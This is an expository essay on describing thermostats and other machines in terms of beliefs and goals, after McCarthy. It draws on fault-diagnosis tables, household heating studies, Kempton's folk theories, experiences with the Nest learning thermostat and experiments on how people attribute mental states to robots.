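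The equivalence is exact only if the error is constant. If the sensor's error grew as the room warmed, its reading would rise from 67 to 69 while the room warmed by less than two degrees, so the heat would go on and off within a narrower range of room temperatures. An observer who knew the usual width of the dead band could then suspect the sensor.

Under McCarthy's three-belief assignment, even the thermostats' beliefs are the same. Only their truth differs, because a room at 62°F is OK for a thermostat set to 62°F but not for one set to 68°F. The table above therefore gives each thermostat a belief about the temperature.

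Jim Dirkes, an engineer, noticed a similar equivalence in EnergyPlus, a program that simulates the energy use of buildings and lets its users add faults. In a mailing-list exchange included in Marrec's post *FaultModel objects* (2014), he wondered what the fault models were for. He thought he could reproduce the effect of a faulty outdoor-air sensor on an economizer, which cools a building with outside air, just by changing the set point at which the economizer switches over. That may well be enough to simulate the effect of a constant error, but a person repairing the system has to know whether to replace a sensor or change a setting.

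### Checks that separate the two thermostats

If the lever is at 62, the thermostat is doing what its setting requires. If it is at 68, something else is wrong.

The repairer can also hold a thermometer beside the sensor and compare it with the thermostat's own reading. In a room at 62°F, the thermometer shows 62 whether or not the sensor is accurate. The thermostat's display, if it has one, shows 68 if the sensor is misreading and 62 if it is sound. Many wall thermostats have a second thermometer on the case, but it can't replace the thermostat's own reading, because it may read 62 correctly while the sensing coil is six degrees out.

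If the lever on a coil thermostat points to 68 but the room stays near 62, the coil may be in the wrong position for the temperature, which we would call a false belief. Or the printed scale may be six degrees out, so that "68" is really a setting of 62, which we would call a wrong goal. The contacts respond only to the gap between the coil and the lever, so turning the coil slightly relative to the lever would correct either fault. The choice of description therefore makes no practical difference to this repair.

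It usually matters whether a repair corrects the belief or the setting. Suppose the person with the misreading sensor gives up and moves the lever to 74°F. The room now stays between 67 and 69°F, as she wanted, because the error and the new setting cancel out. If a technician later replaces the sensor without touching the lever, the thermostat will have a true belief but a goal nobody wants, and the room will climb to between 73 and 75°F.

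### Five faults compared

The same three questions, about belief, goal and action, apply to the other faults. In the table, the user wants 68°F, and the lever is set to 68°F in every row except the last.

| Fault | Belief | Goal | Action | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor reads 6°F high | False: "68" in a room at 62 | Right | Takes effect | A thermometer beside the sensor shows 62, but the thermostat's reading is 68 |
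| Sensor near a hot radiator | True of the air at the sensor, too high for the room | Right | Takes effect | A thermometer beside the sensor agrees with it, but one across the room reads lower |
| Valve stuck open | True: the room is too hot | Right | Fails: the thermostat signals "off" but hot water keeps flowing | The contacts are open, but the radiator stays hot |
| Wires to the furnace cut | True: the room is too cold | Right | Fails: the contacts close but the furnace stays off | The contacts are closed, and the furnace starts if someone connects its two thermostat terminals |
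| Lever at 62 | True | Wrong: 62, not 68 | Takes effect | Read the lever |

The sensor near the radiator is the hardest to classify. Philosophers can dispute whether it is wrong about the room or right about the air around it, but the repairer only needs to know that moving it will help and replacing it won't. A check against a second thermometer can detect a constant error at any time, but it may miss this fault when the heat has been off for hours, because the air by the radiator is then no longer much warmer than the rest of the room.

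A repairer can use the table to decide what to check next. Suppose the room is at 62°F and someone complains of the cold. If the lever is at 62, moving it should be enough. If it is at 68, the repairer checks whether the contacts are closed. Closed contacts mean the thermostat is calling for heat, so the fault is probably in the action. Open contacts mean the sensor is above 67, since they would have closed at 67. The room is at 62, so the belief is false, and a thermometer beside the sensor will show whether the fault is in the sensor or its position.

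This inference relies on the principle of rationality, which lets anyone who knows a machine's goal and signal infer something about its belief. The principle may fail in a faulty machine. For example, dirt between the contacts of the coil thermostat could keep the circuit open at 62°F even though the coil had bent correctly. A repairer who looked only at the signal would suspect the sensor, but the fault would be a failed attempt inside the thermostat.

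The description also does not identify the faulty part. A gas valve stuck shut and a pair of cut wires lead to the same description of the thermostat's belief, goal and action, since in both cases it calls for heat and the furnace stays off. To tell them apart, the repairer has to check whether current reaches the valve. McCarthy accepted that belief descriptions have limits, noting in his 1983 article that repairing a broken alarm clock requires the physical stance. His method for false beliefs also ends with inspecting the mechanism, but only the part that the diagnosis has picked out.

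Some cases don't fit the table. A furnace too small for the house may burn all day without bringing the room to 68, even though the thermostat's belief and goal are right and its action takes effect. Reversed wiring, which runs the furnace when the room is too hot, breaks the link between belief and action. A user can also be uncomfortable at exactly the setting they chose.

A person can organize a diagnosis with this table, but it doesn't show that repairers who think about beliefs find faults faster or make fewer mistakes. McCarthy described cases but did not compare repairers. He was also cautious about usefulness, writing that ascribing knowledge "might well" help with the cut wires and that the blanket manual would "probably" help some users. A repairer could replace the column headings with "reading", "setting" and "output" and do the same checks. Engineers already describe the misreading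 sensor in the top row without the word "belief". *Operational Faults*, part of the manual for the EnergyPlus program, treats a thermostat offset as a fault in which the temperature reading deviates from the actual conditions in a zone of the building.

### A thermostat with more to be wrong about

In *Notes on article for Psychology Today*, McCarthy (1983) planned to elaborate the thermostat until people would find it hard to describe what they knew about it without ascribing mental qualities to it. His draft article describes an imaginary Honeywell system that knows the temperature and humidity each family member prefers and can detect who is in a room. When several people are there, it works out a compromise that takes into account who most recently had to put up with conditions they didn't like.

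Someone in an uncomfortable room might form any of four hypotheses about this system:

- it is trying to do the right thing but can't, because the valve is stuck;
- it regards Grandpa as more important and is keeping the room hot in case he comes in;
- it confuses the speaker with Grandpa;
- it has forgotten what climate the speaker likes.

The stuck valve repeats the failed attempt from McCarthy's house, but he now adds, "But then it should complain." The priority given to Grandpa concerns goals. Confusing the speaker with Grandpa is a false belief about who is in the room, not about the temperature, so checking the temperature sensor would not reveal it.

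The forgotten preference is harder to classify. Moving the lever on an ordinary thermostat from 62 to 68 changes its goal. The Honeywell system's goal is to find a compromise among the people present, and to do that it needs to know each person's preferred temperature. Telling it "I like it hotter" therefore corrects a belief. The same complaint about a cold room, which was explained by a wrong goal in the last row of the table, is explained here by a missing or mistaken belief.

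McCarthy thought that even a child who couldn't read the technical appendix would understand this system in mental terms and could ask for changes such as "Tell it Grandpa's not here now". It would be much harder to give the child an equivalent instruction about the system's sensors and stored records. But McCarthy made up both the system and the child, so this was only a prediction about how people would cope with such machines.

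## Household studies: when the thermostat works and the user is still uncomfortable

A thermostat with an accurate sensor and a working valve can bring a room exactly to its set point and still leave someone there uncomfortable. This is a **goal mismatch**, in which the thermostat achieves its set point but the user doesn't get what they want. The only example among the repair cases was a lever set to 62 when the user wanted 68, and moving the lever fixed it. Household studies describe four kinds of harder cases.

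| Goal mismatch | Example | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The setting does not express what the user wants | Someone who would like 70 chooses 66 to avoid an argument | Talk to the rest of the household |
| Air temperature at one spot is not comfort | The air is at 68, but a person beside a cold window feels chilly | Cover the window, move the chair or raise the setting |
| The user misunderstands what the set point does | Someone chooses 85 to warm the house faster | Explain that the furnace has one speed |
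| The device infers the user's wishes wrongly | A learning thermostat repeats a one-off change every day | Correct the stored schedule |

It can be hard to tell why a household is uncomfortable. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a home trial of a controller that learned from its results. Occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and did so three times in 30 days. The first complaint came on the second day, when the indoor temperature had dropped. At the time of the other two, the set point and the room were both at 18°C (about 64°F), the temperature the occupants had said they preferred at that hour. Perhaps their stated preference didn't suit them that day, or perhaps a draught or a cold wall made 18°C feel colder than usual. The recorded temperatures fit both explanations.

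### Settings chosen for other reasons

People choose a set point for reasons that the number doesn't show. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (Pathak, Kang and colleagues, 2024) collected some of those reasons from 20 households in Massachusetts and Colorado. A change to the thermostat triggered a short survey on the participant's phone, and other surveys arrived at random times. In each one, participants reported what they had done in the past hour and why.

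Of the 220 answers that included a reason, 118 mentioned the respondent's own discomfort, such as "Too cold". But 47% included at least one reason unrelated to feeling hot or cold. Nineteen mentioned another person, such as "Wife", and only one mentioned money. The survey also covered windows, fans, clothing and other things, and its participants were volunteers, so we can't use these figures to estimate what share of thermostat settings misrepresent the setter's comfort. Still, the answers show that we can't safely infer a person's comfort from the thermostat setting.

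If someone turns a thermostat down to 66 for a spouse's sake, the belief-and-goal description gives it the goal of 66. The thermostat makes no mistake by keeping that goal when the spouse goes away for the weekend. Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning), reviewed 541 studies and found a similar ambiguity when people override automatic settings. The same override might correct a bad prediction, settle a household compromise, protect a vulnerable resident or keep the bill down.

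### Air temperature and comfort

Even a person who lives alone and sets the thermostat purely for comfort can choose only an air temperature, which is all a conventional room thermostat measures. Korus-Du and colleagues explain that standard assessments of thermal comfort use five other factors as well. These are the radiant temperature of nearby surfaces, air speed, humidity, the person's clothing and how much heat their body is producing.

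Radiant temperature matters because a person loses heat to cold walls and windows even when the air is warm. Engineers combine air and radiant temperature into an "operative temperature", which in nearly still air is roughly the average of the two. Suppose the air is 68°F but the surfaces around a chair average 60°F. The operative temperature there is (68 + 60) / 2 = 64°F. Until the walls warmed up, the air would have to reach 76°F to bring the operative temperature to 68°F.

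Here the thermostat's belief that the temperature is 68 is true both at the sensor and in the room, unlike in the case of the sensor beside a hot radiator, where the air at the sensor was warmer than the air in the room. McCarthy's simpler assignment is less clear, because it has the thermostat believe that "The room is OK". That belief is true if "OK" means within a degree of the set point, but false if it means comfortable for the person in the chair. A repairer who assumed the second meaning might check the sensor for a fault and find none.

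### Kempton's two theories

Turning up the heat because the walls are cold is reasonable, but many people turn it up because they expect a higher setting to make the furnace heat faster. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) studied householders' beliefs about thermostats and argued that two "folk theories" were common. People learn such theories from experience and from one another, and use them to predict what a device will do.

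According to the **feedback theory**, the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it steady. According to the **valve theory**, the dial controls how much heat the furnace gives out, as a tap controls the flow of water.

Kempton used two sets of interviews in Michigan. The first covered energy use in 30 households and often went into little detail about thermostats. The second consisted of eight interviews with 12 people and focused on comfort and thermostat control. He inferred each theory from the way people talked, the devices they compared with a thermostat, and what they said they would do in imagined situations.

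Kempton's fullest example of the valve theory came from Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties. Bill compared the thermostat to a car's gas pedal and recalled that the air from the vents felt hotter at higher settings. When Kempton asked how a house stays at a steady temperature, Bill answered that the heat coming in has to equal the heat disappearing, and that a person finds the setting that balances them. On this view the person does all the regulating, so the thermostat needs no belief about the room's temperature, just as a gas pedal needs none about the car's speed.

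The feedback theory is much closer to McCarthy's description. Kempton inferred from remarks such as the thermostat "feeling it is too cold" that people who held this theory pictured the thermostat as a little person who switches the furnace on and off according to the temperature.

The two theories disagree about what happens when someone comes home to a house at 60°F and wants it at 68°F. Suppose the furnace has one speed and warms the house by 4°F an hour. After t hours of heating, the temperature is 60 + 4t, whatever the setting. The setting determines only when the furnace stops. The thermostat in the earlier examples turns it off at one degree above the set point.

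| Time | Lever at 68 | Lever at 85 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 60, furnace on | 60, furnace on |
| 1 hour | 64, on | 64, on |
| 2 hours | 68, on | 68, on |
| 2 hours 15 minutes | 69, stops | 69, on |
| 3 hours | between 67 and 69 | 72, on |
| 6 hours 30 minutes | between 67 and 69 | 86, stops |

The house reaches 68 after two hours either way. With the lever at 85, it then warms past what the user wanted and continues for another four and a half hours unless someone turns the lever down. (In a real house the rise would slow, because a warmer house loses heat faster.) The thermostat has done what its setting required, but the user falsely believed that a higher setting would heat the house faster.

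Someone who thinks of the thermostat as a little person can still expect a higher setting to heat the room faster. We usually expect people to try harder when they are further from their goal, and in a room at 60, someone who wants 85 has much further to go than someone who wants 68. A thermostat that "really wants" heat could easily suggest a furnace running at full power. The user also has to know that the furnace runs at a constant rate. Kempton included this in his statement of the feedback theory, but it is a fact about the furnace and doesn't follow from anything the thermostat believes or wants. Some newer equipment does vary its output, so a larger gap can lead to faster heating.

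Kempton pointed out that the valve theory often leads people to act sensibly, so he did not treat it as simple ignorance. People who hold it turn up the heat in colder weather, which helps in houses where some rooms cool more than the one with the thermostat. They also set the dial high for a while when they come in from the cold. Walls and furniture warm more slowly than air, so a person still feels cold when the air reaches its usual temperature, and a brief spell of warmer air makes up for that.

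The valve theory also correctly predicts that lower settings use less fuel. One woman told Kempton that her husband opposed turning the heat down at night because he believed reheating the house would use up whatever they had saved. He was mistaken about how much heat the house loses at different temperatures, which the feedback theory he was reasoning from leaves out. The belief-and-goal description leaves it out too, because it covers only when the thermostat will turn on the heat.

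However, Kempton thought the valve theory encouraged needless adjustments and wasted fuel when people forgot to turn the dial back down. He left open whether converting people to the feedback theory would be worthwhile.

**How common the valve theory was.** Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans used at least part of it. No national survey existed, so he relied on three small groups:

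- Of his own 12 informants, two held the valve theory in full and at least three more held it in part.
- In a study of 38 new houses in Wales, 62% of the residents questioned said that a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full.
- Of 43 students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% said they would set the thermostat above the temperature they wanted to heat a cold house quickly. The figure varied with what the researchers had asked them beforehand.

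These figures support the claim that the belief was common but give little reason to trust the range. The Welsh figure lies outside it, and the students' answers shifted by 22 percentage points depending on the preceding questions. Kempton suspected that most people combined the two theories, though he had no formal data on this.

Kempton also had two years of thermostat records from 26 New Jersey townhouses. In one house, the setting changed mainly around waking, meals and bedtime. In another, it seems to have changed at least hourly whenever someone was awake, and it ranged from 61 to 85°F. Kempton suggested that the people in the second house held the valve theory, but he hadn't been able to interview them, and he acknowledged that a family quarrel over the temperature could produce the same record.

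A later British study, *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, tested Kempton's categories. It found that people held distinct and inaccurate models of both the thermostat and their heating system as a whole. Some of their ideas about thermostats fitted Kempton's feedback theory.

### Four remedies for one uncomfortable room

So far, the user has always chosen the set point. A device that works out for itself what people want can get that wrong too. The imaginary Honeywell system in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* was an early picture of such a device. Each of McCarthy's four explanations for an uncomfortable room calls for a different response:

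- **It can't act, because the valve is stuck.** The family needs a plumber. No instruction to the controller will help, and this is the only one of the four that is not a goal mismatch.
- **It ranks Grandpa higher.** McCarthy imagined Honeywell's psychologists devising a formula that worked out social rank from how loudly people spoke. Telling the controller that Grandpa is out might help for an afternoon, but a lasting cure would mean changing the formula.
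- **It confuses the speaker with Grandpa.** Somebody has to correct the controller's record of who is in the room, or repair whatever it uses to recognise people.
- **It has forgotten what the speaker likes.** The speaker can simply tell it again.

The wrong remedy could make things worse. Suppose the controller mistakes a girl for her grandfather, and she assumes it has forgotten her preference, so she tells it that she likes the room cooler. The controller might well store this as her grandfather's preference. The room would cool down and she would think the problem was solved, until her grandfather came in and found it cold. She would have avoided this if she had first asked what the controller had got wrong about her.

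### Living with a learning thermostat

The Nest, which went on sale in the United States in late 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat there to use machine learning. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had installed one. The interviews took place between February and September 2012. Ten households also kept diaries for three weeks, recording when people came and went, what changes they made to the thermostat and how they reacted to it.

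Two features of the Nest set the temperature based on guesses about the household. After about a week, Auto-Schedule began building a daily programme of temperatures from the changes people made. Auto-Away switched to an energy-saving temperature when the built-in motion sensor had detected nobody for about two hours.

Most participants liked the Nest overall, especially its display and the phone app. Yang and Newman list nine participants who thought it remembered their settings well enough and eight who thought its learning worked poorly. Many in the first group kept regular hours or seldom varied the temperature.

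One man turned the temperature down because his pregnant daughter was visiting and disliked the heat, and his Nest thermostat then repeated the change on other days. He complained that it made assumptions and that he couldn't train it to make different ones. Another man called his Nest "arrogant" because it changed the temperature he had chosen for the evening, and he wondered whether there was a setting to make it less so.

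The father's complaint is easy to restate in terms of beliefs and goals. The Nest was trying to give the household what it wanted, but falsely believed that the household wanted a cooler house every day. The obvious remedy would be to tell the Nest that the change was temporary, but the 2012 model had no convenient way to do that. "Arrogant" is a less useful diagnosis because it doesn't distinguish an unwanted schedule entry from a mistaken switch to the away temperature.

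Several other participants decided that the Nest merely memorised their adjustments. One of them had changed the temperature constantly during the first week, because it was fun, and then found that the schedule was "all over the map". He erased it and afterwards made no more than three changes a day. He could work out what to do by thinking of the Nest as a recorder, without supposing that it had any view of what he wanted. Nest had not published the details of its algorithm, so neither he nor the father could check which description was more accurate.

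A man working at home in Arizona noticed he was getting warm. The house was at about 80°F because the Nest's Auto-Away feature had switched it to the away temperature. He turned the feature off, but still walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it knew he was there. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had been running all day in an empty house.

In a Texas household, Auto-Away had the opposite fault and seldom came on. The owner suspected that he and his wife had taught it this by telling it too often that they were at home. Months later, he concluded that the Nest was in a poor position for detecting people. The first explanation would lead someone to try retraining the Nest, and the second to move it. In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away at some point wasted energy by failing to come on when everyone was out.

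Yang and Newman proposed that such devices let people flag a change as exceptional so that the device would not learn from it. This would have suited the father, who knew that his daughter's visit was temporary. But Yang and Newman doubted that people would always know at the time whether a change was an exception.

McCarthy imagined a child saying "Tell it I like it hotter", and researchers have begun to test heating controls that accept ordinary sentences. *Large Language Model Interface for Home Energy Management Systems* (2025) describes a program that asks people about their preferences and converts the answers into settings. The researchers tested it on simulated householders, played by another language model. The program had most trouble with minimum and maximum temperatures. Asked for a preferred maximum, a simulated householder might answer "between 18 and 19 degrees Celsius", and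 the program would choose an interpretation when it should have asked a further question. Even a direct statement of a wish can therefore leave the device with the wrong goal. A review, *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), found that none of the papers it covered on learning occupants' preferences this way had demonstrated long-term use.

### Interviews, diaries and logs

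Interviews are good evidence of how a person reasons about a thermostat. Bill's answers about vents, gas pedals and cold houses were consistent with each other, so it is reasonable to think he had a theory and wasn't just guessing at each question. But an interview can also prompt ideas the person didn't have before. Under Kempton's questioning, Bill worked out that his parents' thermostat must regulate itself. Seven months later, he said he had discovered this only for the moment and had probably gone back to using his own thermostat as before.

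Memory can also distort what people report. Pathak and colleagues cite research showing that people remember unusual or intense experiences better than ordinary ones and unconsciously reshape their memories to fit their theories. Someone who thinks the thermostat is stubborn may therefore mainly remember the evenings when it seemed stubborn. Diaries and surveys completed soon after the event reduce this problem, but people must still know why they acted and be willing to say.

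In Yang and Newman's diary study, only the person mainly in charge of the Nest wrote the entries. The researchers learned what one pregnant daughter thought of the temperature only through her father. In 18 of the 19 households, the person in charge was a man, and the participants were generally affluent and keen on technology. The study can show that the Nest misread some people's wishes and how those people explained it, but not how often this happened in American homes.

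Automatic logs cover far more people. Méndez, Meier and colleagues used records from 2017 to 2025 for 1,263 California households with Ecobee smart thermostats. Ecobee supplies three named schedules, Home, Sleep and Away, but the households used 517 different names between them, so people evidently had purposes that the defaults didn't cover. A log can record a schedule's name and temperature, but not whether the temperature suited everyone in the house. Korus-Du and colleagues conclude that event logs establish what changed and when, but that explaining a change also requires records of indoor conditions and residents' accounts.

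Measurements are better than interviews for questions such as energy use. Many of Yang and Newman's participants couldn't tell whether the Nest had saved them energy. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall*, a metered trial of Nests in Washington state from 2013 to 2015, found significant savings on average but wide variation between homes. Some people raised their settings after getting the thermostat and others lowered them. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026) cites a less favourable 2021 finding that smart thermostats alone saved no energy, partly because users overrode the algorithms. An override that wastes energy may still make someone comfortable, so neither result shows whether the devices had understood what people wanted.

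### The Nest fault of January 2016

In January 2016, some Nest owners woke up in cold houses because of a fault unrelated to the thermostat's learning. Nick Bilton described his experience in a New York Times column, syndicated by NDTV as *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*. He had set his Nest to 70°F overnight, but his baby woke him at four in the morning. The thermometer in the baby's room read 64°F, and the Nest was off.

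Nest co-founder Matt Rogers blamed a bug in a December software update that took about two weeks to appear. Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline* (2016) reported that the bug drained the battery until the thermostat shut down. In a statement quoted in Green Building Advisor's *Nest Glitch Leaves Some Homeowners Cold*, Nest said that thermostats with software version 5.1.3 or later might not charge their batteries efficiently. Bilton wrote that the problem affected an "untold number" of customers, whereas Higginbotham (2016), in *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues*, called Bilton one of a select few.

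Bilton had asked for 70 and the house was at 64, so his complaint was much like that of someone whose Nest had learned a bad schedule. But his Nest had shut down rather than misread his wishes, and telling it again that he wanted 70 would have done nothing. His case also differs from the one with the cut wires, where the thermostat still registered the cold. A Nest that has shut down neither registers the temperature nor calls for heat, so there is no current belief to correct and no attempt to trace.

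An owner would have learned more from the blank display than from asking what the Nest believed. The repair was also entirely physical at first. Owners had to take the thermostat off the wall, charge it through a USB cable for 15 minutes, put it back, press a series of buttons and then charge it again for at least an hour.

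## Experiments on explaining machines in mental terms

McCarthy's suggestion that the word "think" would help some owners of an electric blanket is a claim about people, so experiments can test it. Most of the relevant experiments use robots, and they measure different things:

- whether people use mental words for a machine;
- whether they believe the words are literally true;
- whether the words help them find and fix faults.

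McCarthy claimed that describing a machine in mental terms can help people understand it. Whether people believe the machine has a mind is a separate question. A person can say that the blanket's control "thinks" the room is hot without believing that it has a mind, and someone who does believe it might still leave the control on the radiator.

### How readily people use mental words

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, had 106 Italian speakers choose between mental and mechanical explanations of the behaviour of the humanoid robot iCub. Each of 34 items had three photographs of iCub doing something, such as grasping or pointing, and two sentences explaining the behaviour. One sentence gave a mental state as the explanation, such as curiosity, and the other gave a mechanical cause, such as calibration. Participants moved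 a slider towards the sentence they found more plausible, on a scale from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

The average was 40.73, slightly on the mechanical side. Marchesi and colleagues emphasise that this is well above zero, but that shows little, since the average would be zero only if every participant pushed the slider all the way to the mechanical end every time. The differences between items are more informative. The average for a single item ranged from 10 to 78, so people readily gave the same robot a mental explanation in one scene and a mechanical one in another. Of the 89 participants who had no experience with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 above.

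These participants only rated sentences the researchers had written. For *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019), de Graaf and Malle collected people's own explanations of what robots and humans did. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf summarise the result as showing that people spontaneously explained robots with the same concepts they use for humans, including beliefs and desires. Participants also rated how intentional each behaviour was, and the ratings for robots largely matched those for humans doing the same things. But *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, a discussion of research methods, cautions that such surveys use written scenarios or pictures, so they record how people think about a behaviour, which may differ from how they react when they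 see it.

An earlier experiment by Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) also found that participants explained the behaviour of a person and a humanoid robot similarly. But according to Marchesi and colleagues, participants were less confident in their judgements about the robot.

Results depend heavily on what researchers count as a mental explanation. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots. Each person read about 10 chores the robot had done and wrote the explanation they would expect it to give for each. Between 64% and 74% of the 1,800 explanations were mental, depending on the robot, with the lowest share for a Toyota robot that looks hardly human.

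However, Kopecka and Such counted "The fridge was empty" as mental because the robot must have perceived the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" because it states a desire. By the same rule, "The room was cold" would be a mental explanation of why a thermostat turned on the heat. The share of explanations with an explicit word such as "knows" or "wants" must therefore have been lower than these figures. An explanation that mentioned the robot's sensors counted as non-mental. Only four explanations mentioned feelings.

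It is uncertain how far these findings apply to thermostats. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022), in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, reviewed 155 studies and found that people attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans. A wall thermostat has no face and doesn't move around or converse, so people probably use mental words for it less readily than for humanoid robots. The review also found that self-reports sometimes conflict with behavioural or neurological measures. In a later review of self-report questionnaires for humanoid robots, Galvez and Hanono (2024) examined 501 papers, kept 11, and concluded that the field still had no standard instrument.

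### Using a word and believing it

Datteri (2025) separates attributing mental states to a robot from believing that those states are real. De Graaf and Malle did not set out to test whether people hold that belief, though Datteri thinks their results are relevant because the explanations were spontaneous. Other writers treat attribution as a kind of belief. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) discusses a definition on which a person attributes a state to a robot only if she believes the robot is in that state. By that definition, a blanket manufacturer who prints "think" in quotation marks in a manual is probably not attributing a mental state, although the manual is just as useful.

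People's answers may also depend on whether researchers ask them directly if a robot has a mind. Kopecka and Such contrast their result with an earlier study in which participants explicitly judged this, and credited a robot with mental capacities only when it looked sufficiently human. Kopecka and Such suggest that people may perceive a mind automatically but hesitate to affirm it when they stop to think. They also suggest that the description their own participants read, which said the robot worked autonomously and explained its actions, could alone have prompted answers about what it knew and wanted.

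People sometimes attribute more to a machine than its designers built into it. Thellman and de Graaf report an online experiment in which 155 people watched a man or woman try to deceive Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot looked away. Nineteen percent explained the robot's behaviour by attributing to it a belief that the human was deceiving it. In a later bargaining task, these participants were less willing than the others to accept unfair offers from the robot. We can't tell whether the attribution caused this, since these participants may have differed from the others in other ways. If a manual says that a device "thinks" the room is hot, readers may attribute other thoughts to it that it doesn't have.

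### Knowing what a machine can sense

A person has to know what information reaches a machine to trace its fault to a false belief. *Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) reports four experiments with 155 people on this problem.

Participants watched videos of the robot Pepper with two baskets, one of which held a ball. Someone drew a curtain in front of the robot, moved the ball to the other basket, and then asked the robot where the ball was. The robot answered by pointing. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms the participant looked at just before it pointed. If the participant looked at the arm on the side of the original basket, this implied that they expected the robot to believe, falsely, that the ball was still there.

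With a blackout curtain, 11 of 13 such looks went to the arm on the side of the old basket, so most people assumed that the robot couldn't see through the cloth. With a transparent shower curtain, only 4 of 10 went there, which is close to chance. Participants seemed unsure whether the robot could see through it, as any human could, though ten looks are too few to show much. In another experiment the baskets made distinctive noises, and Thellman and Ziemke concluded that all eight people who looked at an arm expected the robot to have heard the ball move. But their article is inconsistent about which arm people with that expectation would look at, so the result is hard to use.

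People learned quickly by watching the robot. Some saw it point correctly despite the blackout curtain, and others saw it fail despite the transparent one. Their predictions were right 26% of the time on the first trial, 64% on the second, after they had seen the robot answer once, and around 70% on the remaining three.

The last experiment was the closest counterpart to the blanket manual. Before each video, 32 participants read a sentence about what the robot could or couldn't perceive, for example that it could see through things humans can't. Another 33 read nothing. The informed group made 24 correct predictions out of 38 (63%), and the other group made 16 out of 36 (44%). The difference was not statistically significant, and Thellman and Ziemke concluded that verbal information might not help much.

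However, the data don't rule out a large benefit. If we treat the 74 predictions as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 percentage points worse with the information to 41 points better. In the blackout trial, the informed group did 42 points better, a significant difference.

Even a clear result would not have settled McCarthy's claim, which concerns how to word the information. Thellman and Ziemke compared giving participants some information with giving them none. Their participants also had to work out the robot's behaviour for themselves, whereas the blanket manual told owners what would happen.

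### Which explanations help people fix a failure

Thellman and Ziemke asked people to predict what a robot would do, whereas Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, asked people why a robot had failed and what would fix the problem. A simulated robot tried to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and failed for one of six reasons. Some were visible, such as an object out of reach, and others were internal, such as a controller error.

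Das and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded 10 who made no mistakes in a first round without explanations. The remaining 70 then diagnosed 12 more failures, with explanations that depended on their group. For a hidden object, the explanations were roughly these:

| Group | Explanation |
| --- | --- |
| None | No explanation |
| Action | The robot could not find the object |
| Action and context | The robot could not find the object because it is hidden from view |
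| Action and history | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object |
| Action, history and context | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object because it is hidden from view |

Each person was scored on how much they improved over the first round, using a measure that penalises both wrong diagnoses and missed ones. People whose explanations included context improved significantly more at naming the cause than people who got no explanation or one that gave only the action, with or without history. They also improved more at choosing a remedy than people who got no explanation. History helped people name the cause, but its overall effect on choosing a remedy was not significant. Explanations that combined action, history and context worked best. In a second experiment with 41 people, explanations generated by a trained model for failures in an office worked about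 as well as ones written by hand.

"The robot could not find the object" reports only a failed attempt, like McCarthy's remark that his controller "tried" but "couldn't". "Because it is hidden from view" gives the reason, as "because the valve is stuck" does for the controller. On this evidence, a person who has to repair something needs to know why an attempt failed, not only that it did. This is not very surprising, since an explanation with context nearly states the cause. The experiment had only 13 to 15 people in each group, which was too few to detect modest differences.

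Das and colleagues varied the information in the explanations but did not compare mental with mechanical wording. "The robot does not know where the object is" and "the detector returned no match" convey much the same fact, and the study's results do not show which would have worked better.

### The missing comparison

There seems to be no published experiment in which people diagnose a thermostat or similar device from either a mental or a mechanical description. Several studies come close. *Connecting the dots*, by Woźniak, Walczak and colleagues, examines how non-experts understand smart homes and diagnose their problems. Revell designed a home-heating interface to give users a more suitable model of the system, and included a pilot experiment in a thesis. *Tell Me More?*, by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, examines what people need to know about a software agent to correct it. *Don't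 touch that dial*, by Heatherly, Baker and Canfield (2023), reports an online experiment on whether people accept automatic changes to their smart thermostat settings.

Turner and Sobolewska argue in *Mental models, magical thinking and individual differences* that people are capable of both mechanical and mental styles of thinking. If so, a manufacturer could not simply count mechanical and mental thinkers and write for the larger group, because the same reader might do well with "think" for one fault and "sensor" for another. An experiment would also need to include several kinds of fault.

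### An experiment that would test the manual

Researchers could randomly assign adults with no training in heating repair to read one of three short manuals for the same thermostat. The manuals would differ in sentences like these:

| Manual | Sentence about placement |
| --- | --- |
| Mental | Near a radiator, the thermostat will think the room is hotter than it is and turn off the heat too soon. |
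| Mechanical | Near a radiator, the thermostat will read a higher temperature than the room's and turn off the heat too soon. |
| Instructions only | Do not put the thermostat near a radiator. |

The mental and mechanical manuals must contain the same facts. Otherwise, the different facts might cause a difference between the groups, as they did in Das and colleagues' experiment. The third manual would show whether either explanation is better than a bare instruction. A fourth, with quotation marks around "think", could test McCarthy's view that the manufacturer could have left the quotation marks out.

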